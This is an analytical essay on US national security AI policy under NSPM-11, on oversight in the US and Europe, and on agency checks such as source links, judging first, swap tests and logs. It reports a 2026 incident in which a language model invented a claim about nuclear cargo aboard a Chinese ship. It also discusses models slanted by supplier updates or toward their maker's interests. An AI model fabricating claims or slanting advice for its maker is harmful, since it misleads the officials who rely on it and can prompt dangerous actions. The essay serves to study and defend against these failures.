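The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". It directs agencies to accelerate their use of AI under four pillars:

- **Adoption:** make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay.
- **Adaptation:** take commercial or open-source systems from varied suppliers and fit them to the task.
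- **Assurance:** make sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test them.
- **Accountability:** hold commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system that staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers will probably notice this clause most. It is a response to the dispute with Anthropic over who controls a model after delivery.

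NSPM-11 could also make it harder for a supplier's update to slant a model's answers unnoticed. If an update made the answers slightly more alarming, the agency should at least know that the supplier had changed something. To learn how the update affects judgements about foreign laboratories, the agency would have to put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers before approving it. NSPM-11 does not define a material change, so a supplier might regard a small shift in tone as routine maintenance.

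As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year, for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

These exceptions under NSPM-11 are similar in length to the 2024 waivers, but they let an agency keep a supplier that has broken the policy, whereas the waivers let an agency skip a precaution. Because the pillars also prohibit ideological bias, an agency could in principle use the clause against a company that kept delivering biased models. The agency could equally use the clause against a company that kept insisting on limits to how the government uses its models.

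Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban largely restates existing law, although a supplier that broke it repeatedly could now lose its contract. The ban on ideological bias goes further, but the memorandum does not include "ideological bias" among the 11 terms it defines. The ban might not cover a model that overrates the danger of foreign laboratories, because such a model may have no recognisable ideology.

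A system is "reliable" if it performs as required without failure, and "steerable" if people can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Reliability is easy to check in a translation tool, but it may take years to find out whether a tool has correctly judged a foreign government's intentions. An agency can push a steerable model towards caution or alarm, so steerability protects against a supplier's bias but also makes it easier for the agency to add its own.

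### What changed for analysis

The two sets of rules start from different worries. The 2024 Framework was mostly about what AI might do to people and to decisions. NSPM-11 is mostly about whether agencies can get advanced AI quickly and whether a supplier can take it away. Their effect on intelligence analysis differs accordingly:

| | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis based solely on AI output | Allowed only with a warning to the reader | No specific rule |
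| AI as sole producer of finished intelligence | Allowed after risk assessment, testing and other precautions | No specific rule |
| Over-reliance by analysts | Processes and training to reduce it, for high-impact uses | A training curriculum covering AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Testing | Required for high-impact uses, with an independent evaluation where practicable | Required across national security agencies, with no mention of an independent evaluator |
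| Slant | Check for harmful bias, including between demographic groups | Ban on embedding ideological bias |
| Changes by the supplier | Regular monitoring of high-impact systems | No material change without government knowledge and approval |
| Published figures | Annual number of waivers | None required |

NSPM-11 does not limit its testing requirement to high-impact uses, so it should cover a tool for sorting reports that the Framework probably missed. But the qualities it names for testing are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A sorting tool could be secure, available and compatible with the agency's other systems and still favour one kind of report.

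The clearest change for officials is the loss of the warning rule. NSPM-11 does not require any agency to tell them when no person contributed to the analysis they are reading. Directive 203 still requires analysts to describe their methodologies, and agencies can still choose to label machine-made products, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already did in 2025.

### What happened to the deadlines

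NSPM-11 left much of the detail for later. The Pentagon had until 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had the same deadline to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The White House also promised a classified annex, and officials were to draw up a plan for computing resources, including a test range for national security AI.

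More tasks were due on 3 October, the 120-day deadline. Agencies were to speed up procurement from several suppliers, create a training curriculum, and start sharing data and models. The Pentagon, working through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI. They and the NSA's director also had to deliver a joint strategy for managing AI's risks.

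Neither the governance policy nor a revised Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish either document, so they may still have met the deadlines. White House advisers review the testing methods and the risk strategy "prior to publication", but officials need to publish the methods only "where appropriate".

The governance policy matters most for intelligence analysis, because it could restore much of what the White House rescinded. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate." Those rules, which the budget office issued in April 2025, require impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight for high-impact AI. The new system could closely resemble the old one if the drafters copied these rules, but they could also use the qualifier to leave most of them out, and outsiders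 would have no way to tell.

The choice of committee may also shape the policy. A week after NSPM-11, Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems in a separate memorandum. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and it includes the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence's office, the budget office and the NSA. The committee mainly handles cybersecurity. Its members know how to keep an adversary out of a system, but checking whether an AI system's output overstates what a fermentation tank can do takes different skills.

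The agencies' efforts to adopt AI quickly are easier to see. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the CIA has created an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The NSA planned to begin a reorganisation in October that would give it a mission centre for AI. Both changes fit the memorandum's emphasis on adoption, but neither sets out how analysts should handle a model's draft.

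The Pentagon has set more specific rules for software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Development teams must also record which models, versions and significant data sets they used. MeriTalk does not connect the instruction with NSPM-11, but the instruction shows that a department can write concrete rules for AI output without banning it.

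An agency could apply the same rules to assessments. If it recorded which model and version was used for each draft, it could trace every judgement affected by a faulty update, much as a proper database would have let agencies trace every assessment that used the fabricator's report on Iraq. Code is easier to review than an assessment, though, because a reviewer can run it and see whether it fails.

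### What Congress has put into law

A president can replace a memorandum but cannot use one to repeal a statute. Some duties that the 2024 Framework built on are statutory and therefore remain in force without it. Congress had already given responsibilities to agencies' AI officials in the defence authorisation act for 2023. A separate law requires agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers, who must report regularly. Those officers can ask whether an AI system exposes Americans' messages, but checking whether a judgement about a foreign laboratory is slanted would usually fall outside their job.

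Congress passes an intelligence authorisation act in most years, which it can use to set rules or demand reports. The act for 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, six months before NSPM-11, so lawmakers could not have used it to respond to the loss of the 2024 Framework. After the change, Nguyen urged Congress to put the new directive's main elements into the coming defence and intelligence acts, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and money for independent evaluation.

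One practical reason for legislation is that NSPM-11 does not settle whether a supplier, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what AI may lawfully do, which was the question behind the Anthropic dispute. Until Congress acts, agencies will mostly apply the executive branch's reading of "lawful".

### Britain and Europe

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how agencies intercept messages, hack devices and hold bulk data. Judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants before agencies can use them, and a panel of technical experts advises on new technology. Inspectors also visit the agencies, and they could reasonably ask how an AI system searches intercepted messages and who sees the results.

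The commissioner oversees the use of these powers. If GCHQ used AI to pick out a person's calls, the commissioner could examine whether the search was lawful and proportionate. If an analyst then used a language model to judge what the calls meant, those who manage assessment would be responsible for the accuracy of her judgement. Britain has professional standards for intelligence assessment, including its own scale of probability words, but the commissioner does not grade assessments against them.

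Inspection also depends on what agencies disclose. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some of its data unlawfully. MI5 reported the problem itself, but well after some of its staff first learned of the risks. An agency would find it even harder to report a slant in an AI system's output if none of its staff had noticed it.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The exclusion follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

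The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if an intelligence service lends a face-recognition system to ordinary police for criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. Suppliers that sell general-purpose models in the EU also have duties, such as documenting how they trained and tested the models. A French or German agency that buys such a model may benefit from that documentation, even though the Act does not regulate how its analysts use the model.

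The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states that includes Britain, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. Parties to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all.

Human rights law applies to surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system of bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because agencies did not have to include the categories of search terms in their warrant applications. A court could extend this reasoning to AI by requiring an agency to describe what its system looks for when it sorts intercepted material. That might be difficult if the model has learned its own criteria. The requirement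 would also rest on the right to privacy, so it would not give a claim to an official whom the system had misled.

### Who can look inside

The congressional intelligence committees have the strongest formal oversight position in the United States. Agencies must keep them fully and currently informed, and Congress controls the agencies' money. The committees can ask for an AI system's test results or for every assessment it helped draft, but they have to know what to ask for. NSPM-11 directs agencies to report their contract exceptions to the White House and does not mention Congress. A committee would want to see a list of high-impact uses first, but with the annual inventory gone, an agency may no longer keep one unless the governance policy requires it.

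Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can see classified records and interview analysts. An inspector general could compare the original reports on the laboratory with what the sorter delivered. But the law lets the CIA's director stop an inspection to protect vital national security interests, although the director must then tell the congressional intelligence committees. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. Their successors have the same legal powers but may use them more cautiously.

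In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provided a rare look at how AI rules work in practice. It surveyed 10 officials about 10 military AI projects, some of which processed surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO asked about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo.

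Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles came in "a memo", not a binding instruction.

The GAO surveyed 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of four in 10 would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The staffing figures are more certain. The Pentagon had authorised 10 posts in the division that helps teams apply the principles and had filled three by February, which is roughly one person for every 100 projects.

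These were Pentagon projects, so the results do not show how well the CIA or NSA follows its own rules. The GAO has traditionally found it harder to examine intelligence agencies, which have preferred to answer to the intelligence committees.

Courts are poorly placed to review a slanted assessment. The 2024 Framework and NSPM-11 both state that they create no rights enforceable against the government, so someone an agency wrongly labelled a threat could not sue for a breach of either. She could still argue that the agency had violated a statute or the Constitution, if she learned what had happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain, or nearly certain, to intercept their messages. WuXi and Anthropic were able to sue because the government had named them.

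The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine AI in surveillance, but it needs a quorum of three members to formally adopt findings or recommendations. It lacked a quorum when its staff published their Section 702 report in April 2026. Its legal remit also centres on efforts to prevent terrorism, so even a full board would have little standing to examine an AI system's assessment of a foreign state's laboratory.

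One official now holds several of the remaining powers to limit how intelligence agencies use AI. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House group meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. As director, Clayton is responsible for the analytic standards and shares responsibility for the new testing methods. He may be able to make 18 agencies follow a common rule, which a weaker official could not do. He would also have to decide whether to publicise faults in the agencies' AI while promoting the technology for the president.

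### Whether the new rules are enough

The privacy group EPIC thinks NSPM-11 leaves agencies without usable instructions. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the old rules listed prohibited uses and minimum precautions, while the new text refers to rights without explaining how to protect them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

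The objection about wording is fair, but the wording may have little practical effect, since a memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights. The complaint about missing instructions is stronger. However, the White House had ordered a governance policy to supply them, and EPIC wrote four days after the signing, long before that policy was due.

The administration argues in its defence that the old rules slowed agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the 2024 memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The Framework did tell chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion, presumably one of the mandates the White House meant, but it contained no rule favouring a single supplier. The fact sheet cites no project that the precautions delayed, so outsiders cannot weigh the time saved against the protection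 lost.

NSPM-11 also had support outside the administration. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change. He thinks both administrations took the right approach to military AI by keeping people responsible and accountable. But he questions whether the people in the chain of command can be trusted, because accountability through it works only if they respect outside checks.

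That argument works better for autonomous weapons than for intelligence assessments. When a weapon hits the wrong building, people can see the damage and ask which commander approved its use. An agency head is just as accountable in principle if an AI system that sorts reports leaves out four on vaccines, but neither she nor anyone above her has a reason to open an inquiry.

Nguyen's proposal to turn the directive into law would make its protections harder to withdraw. However, the directive does not mention intelligence assessments produced by AI alone. If lawmakers wanted officials to know when no person had contributed to an assessment, they would have to take that rule from the 2024 Framework and replace the word "solely", because a single edit by a person could exempt an assessment from the rule.

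## Checks inside an agency

A rule that stops applying once a person has edited an assessment assumes that the edit made the assessment safer. Officials make a similar assumption when they promise to keep a "person in the loop", someone who must approve an action before it happens. An incident in spring 2026 is the best public test of that promise. According to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese article that relays a CNN report of 18 September, a language model invented a claim that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The US military had the claim, and armed troops took off to board the ship and seize the cargo. Officials who were still looking for corroboration discovered that the claim was false with minutes to go.

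An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which had apparently combined classified intercepts with material from the internet. One person familiar with the episode said it could have started a war with China. If this second-hand account is right, people in the loop stopped the operation, but only after others, including the analyst and whoever sent the troops, had let the claim through.

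A reviewer stops a false claim only if she looks into it, has the evidence to recognise it as false and acts in time. If reviewers look into 80% of false claims, recognise 60% of those and act in time on 90% of the ones they recognise, they will stop about 43% of false claims (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). Reviewers can check a claim about a ship's cargo. But if the model leaves out reports that the cargo was harmless, they have no false claim to look into, and the 80% falls close to zero. Having a human reviewer is therefore not enough unless she also has time and something to check against, which an agency can provide in several ways.

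### What British officials wanted in 2024

The study by Hughes and colleagues predates the current models and is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the most detailed public account of what senior officials want before they act on AI-assisted intelligence. Above all, the officials wanted assurance about the model. One said they could not make a policy decision without first discussing the model with experts. Another admitted they knew too little about AI to feel confident deciding. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut the others out of parts of it. In a real crisis, the less technical officials might defer to a colleague who sounded sure.

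Britain had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems in government at the time. Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal accreditation programme in which each agency would also approve a system for a particular problem. Assessments would stay in plain language, with technical details available on request, and experts would offer short briefings before major decisions. Accreditation would have to be repeated because machine-learning models can get worse over time, as they did in 91% of cases in research the study cites.

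The study also proposed that analysts reduce technical measures such as error rates to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine those into a single rating. The rating would help them choose the probability words that ministers read. This is practical, but a single rating hides the direction of the errors, as the overall recall figure did for the sorter in the laboratory case.

Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as they became more familiar with AI. That could happen even if the systems had not become more reliable.

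More recent writing focuses more on who is responsible for the work. Martin's September 2026 essay for the CIA divides what officials delegate into "senses and sense-making". An agency that checks only whether a model reported the facts correctly has not checked the sense-making. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a series of decisions that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, had already called for the US analytic standards to be updated to make clear who is responsible for the analysis.

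The Cipher Brief reported in June 2026 that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite the output of AI systems. Open questions included how much confidence should accompany that output and how to distinguish it from human judgement.

### Marking sentences and tracing them to sources

Marking the text is the most direct answer to the second question. A drafting tool can record whether a machine or a person wrote each sentence, and link each factual claim to the intercept, image or document behind it so that a reviewer can check the source. If the claim about the Chinese ship had carried such a link, anyone who followed it should have found that the intercept did not mention nuclear parts.

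Checking every link takes time, so reviewers will probably check a sample. Suppose an assessment makes 40 sourced claims, two of which have no support in their sources, and each check takes six minutes. A reviewer who checks ten claims at random spends an hour and has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. Checking 20 takes two hours and raises the chance to 76%. She can do better by starting with the claims that the key judgement depends on.

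Labelling text as human or machine-written works less well when people and machines write together. If a model drafts "the equipment supports a weapons programme" and the analyst changes "supports" to "probably supports", either label would mislead. A third label for edited text would soon cover most of the page, and readers would stop noticing it. Labels can also backfire. Hughes and colleagues warn that details about an AI tool could lead officials to give the tool more weight and disregard other sources.

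Citing a source for every sentence would also not show what information the model never received. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, who works for the AI company Legion Intelligence, gives the example of an analyst who pastes the body of a report into an AI system without the context around it. He points out that the reviewer, unlike the analyst, does not know what was left out.

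### Recording a judgement first

An agency can also have the analyst write down her own estimate and reasons before she sees the system's. In the invented case, she would record 40% before the system showed her 80%. If she then moved to 60%, her reviewer could ask which piece of evidence had changed her mind. Pfaff warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A written first estimate would at least show how much the analyst changed her estimate after seeing the system's.

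Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so analysts who could choose their own settings might well switch the check off.

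The records would become more useful as events settled some of the questions, such as whether a ministry would announce a new programme by June. The agency could then compare analysts' first and final estimates with the outcomes. If the first estimates missed by an average of 30 points and the final ones by 24, the system would be helping. The agency could also randomly assign analysts to two groups, give both the same file, and let only one group use the system. The difference between the groups' judgements would directly measure the system's influence.

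The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. If reading the 15 reports takes three hours and reading a summary takes ten minutes, judging first loses most of the time the system saves, so an agency would probably reserve the check for key judgements. Analysts in a hurry could also type in a placeholder to unlock the answer. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* describes how digital platforms that reward speed can make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error. The CIA's leaders are adding to the pressure for speed. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the agency's director said a risk-free approach doesn't exist and that "we have to move fast".

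Having analysts form their own judgment before they see the AI's does not protect against software that filters the reports they read. If the software has already removed four vaccine reports, the analysts' independent estimates start from the same distorted set.

### Swap tests

In a swap test, an analyst alters one fact that should not affect the answer and checks whether the system's estimate changes. For example, the analyst could make two copies of a file on a laboratory, differing only in the country named, and ask the system about each one how likely it is that the laboratory makes weapons.

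Suppose she asks 20 times with each copy. The estimates average 64% for country A and 52% for country B, and individual answers typically vary by 10 points. The difference that chance alone would typically produce between the two averages is:

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 3.2 points

The 12-point gap is nearly four times as large as the difference chance would typically produce, so it is unlikely to be chance. If she had asked each copy only once, chance would typically have produced a difference of about 14 points, and she could not have concluded anything. The gap also changes the wording, because under the US analytic standards 64% is "likely" and 52% is a "roughly even chance".

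She still has to decide whether the country should affect the estimate. If country A once hid a weapons programme and country B never did, a careful human analyst would also give country A a higher estimate. To avoid making excuses for the system afterwards, she should write down in advance how large a gap the difference in their records justifies. If she decides that it should multiply the odds by 1.5, country B's 52% would rise to about 62%, and the remaining 2 points could easily be chance. If the countries have similar records, their records don't explain the 12-point gap.

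Other facts can be swapped in the same way:

| What the tester changes | What a moved estimate could reveal | Why some movement might be justified |
|---|---|---|
| The country named | A lean for or against that state | Countries have different records |
| The language of the question | Uneven training text | The translation may change the meaning |
| The user's stated opinion | A tendency to agree with the user | The user may have evidence of her own |
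| The company a draft rule would cover | A lean towards the supplier | Companies have different safety records |

When researchers have run such tests, models have given different advice depending on which country they were advising, and different answers about the war in Ukraine depending on the language of the question.

A swap test can produce 40 answers in minutes, but preparing the file takes longer. If the copy for country B still mentions a river or a ministry in country A, the system may identify the real country. The test also finds only slants related to the fact that was changed. A system that exaggerated the danger of every laboratory by 15 points would give the same answer for both countries and pass. To find that slant, the agency would need old cases in which it eventually learned the truth, preferably ones absent from the model's training data.

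### Why a second model is a weak second opinion

An agency could look for such errors by consulting another company's model. Hughes and colleagues recommended comparing several models' outputs, along with human review, and their participants suggested having one AI system challenge another's conclusions. A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

If *n* models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is *r*, the effective number of independent opinions is:

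n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that one model's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors rise and fall together. The formula comes from working out how much the average of the models' estimates varies, then finding how many independent models would give an equally steady average. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5:

| Number of models | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.6 |
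|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

If each model's estimate is typically 15 points out, the average of five independent models would be about 7 points out. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would still be about 12 points out. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would count as fewer than 1.7 independent models.

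Measurements suggest that models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose a wrong answer at random would agree only 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when from different companies. An agency that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

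The 60% is a rate of agreement on wrong answers, so it should not go into the formula as *r*. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Nobody has published the correlation for intelligence judgements, and it may differ a lot between translating a phone call and guessing a government's intentions.

A second model is still useful for finding disagreements. If one model gives 80% and another 45%, the analyst knows to look more closely, but she learns much less when both give 80%.

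A person may give a better second opinion than another model because people make different mistakes. If an analyst is as accurate as a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their two opinions are worth about 1.7 independent ones. That is about as many as an unlimited number of models would provide if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. But the correlation between the analyst's errors and the model's will rise if she sees its answer before forming her own, which is another reason to have her judge first.

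### Review by other agencies

Analysts at another agency can be more independent still, because they may have different sources and may not have seen the system's output. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council brings the agencies' views together in joint assessments. This process is slow, and it can fail when every agency relies on the same AI system to sort intelligence or on the same source, as with Curveball in 2002.

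Reuters reported on 3 November 2026 that this kind of review had weakened (Banco and Landay, 2026, *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*). Reuters said the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, during a turf war with the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of countries such as Iran and Russia. The council also lost staff, and two people familiar with the matter said it had slowed production. Five current and former officials said that none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

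The agencies dispute some of this. An official from the director's office said the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines", and a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. The CIA kept sharing intelligence with the council and working with it on some reports. Another version of the story, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, adds that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months.

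The CIA was preparing to give its analysts AI co-workers while fewer of their judgements were being jointly authored, though the report does not attribute that decline to AI. If an AI co-worker tended to favour the weapons explanation for the laboratory, analysts at other agencies would have fewer chances to object.

### Logs

If nobody objects in time, a later reviewer will want to know what the analyst saw. The agency therefore has to log the question, the model and its version, its standing instructions, the documents it received, its answer and the changes the analyst made. The reviewer can't rely on asking the question again, because models often give different answers to the same question and suppliers replace old models. If the model sorts reports, the log should also list those it rejected. Otherwise the reviewer will see only the 15 reports that reached the analyst and miss the five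 that were rejected.

Logs could help an agency trace the effects of a faulty update and preserve reasoning that agencies now lose. The article in The Cipher Brief on replacing the intelligence cycle points out that finished reports leave out the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. It proposes making a searchable, auditable log the main product, with AI tools recording much of it. Suitor similarly wants each assessment to include a record of what the AI system proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected, although his company would benefit if agencies bought systems that kept such records.

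No public study shows that such logs improve intelligence judgements, and they have drawbacks. A record of every question analysts ask would be very valuable to a foreign spy. In surveillance, the log could become another store of private messages. Analysts might also avoid exploring an unwelcome hypothesis if their superiors could read about it later. That risk seems serious in the United States, where two former officials and one current official told Banco and Landay that some analysts were taking care not to contradict the White House for fear of retaliation. An agency could reduce the risk if only its inspector general could open the full log and analysts trusted that arrangement.

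The usual way for logs to fail is probably more mundane: the agency keeps them and nobody reads them.

### Working without the system

In a fallback drill, analysts do part of their normal work without the AI system. This gives them practice and shows how much longer the work takes and how much worse the result is. Pilots can also lose skill by relying on autopilot, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. The evidence that AI could have this effect on intelligence analysts is indirect. It comes mostly from studies such as the one of Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to it. *Automating the Action Officer*, a War on the Rocks essay by a former national security staff officer, warns that too much automation would weaken staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

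A monthly one-day drill would take about 5% of analysts' working time. Managers would be tempted to schedule it for quiet days, when it would reveal little about how the agency would cope in a crisis.

Drills are also a good time to read what the sorter rejected. Suppose analysts read 300 rejected items, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true share of relevant items is probably below 3 divided by the number checked, or 1% here, with 95% confidence. If the sorter rejected a million items, up to 10,000 relevant ones could still be among them. To lower that limit to 100, the analysts would have to read 30,000 items and find nothing, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

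Reviewers could make the sample more useful by drawing more of it from documents where a miss would matter most, such as health-ministry paperwork in a language the software handles badly. But they can do this only if they already suspect where the software is weak.

### When the advice concerns the supplier

An agency's analysts may have to advise on a matter in which its AI supplier has a stake, such as whether the government should require a licence for the supplier's latest model. If the analysts use the supplier's models for this work, those models help to shape the rules the supplier must follow.

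US law bars federal officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest. An agency could apply this principle to AI by listing the subjects on which each supplier's models may not sort, summarise or draft material. No public evidence shows that a model has slanted an agency's advice in its maker's favour, but makers have an incentive to allow such a slant, and it would be hard to detect. A swap test could help by replacing the supplier's name in a draft regulation with a rival's and checking whether the model's advice changes, but it would not detect a general bias against regulating AI.

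Choosing a replacement is difficult. A rival's model also creates a conflict of interest, because its maker might gain from stricter rules on a competitor. All commercial suppliers have a stake in rules that would cover every AI company, so for those rules the agency would need people or a model that it had trained and controlled itself. Either would probably be slower or less capable. The agency would still need the company's own researchers to explain what their newest model can do, but it would know that the explanation came from them.

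Analysts would most easily break the rule by accident. An analyst might write the licensing advice without any AI system, as the rule required, but search for evidence with a tool that ran on the supplier's model.
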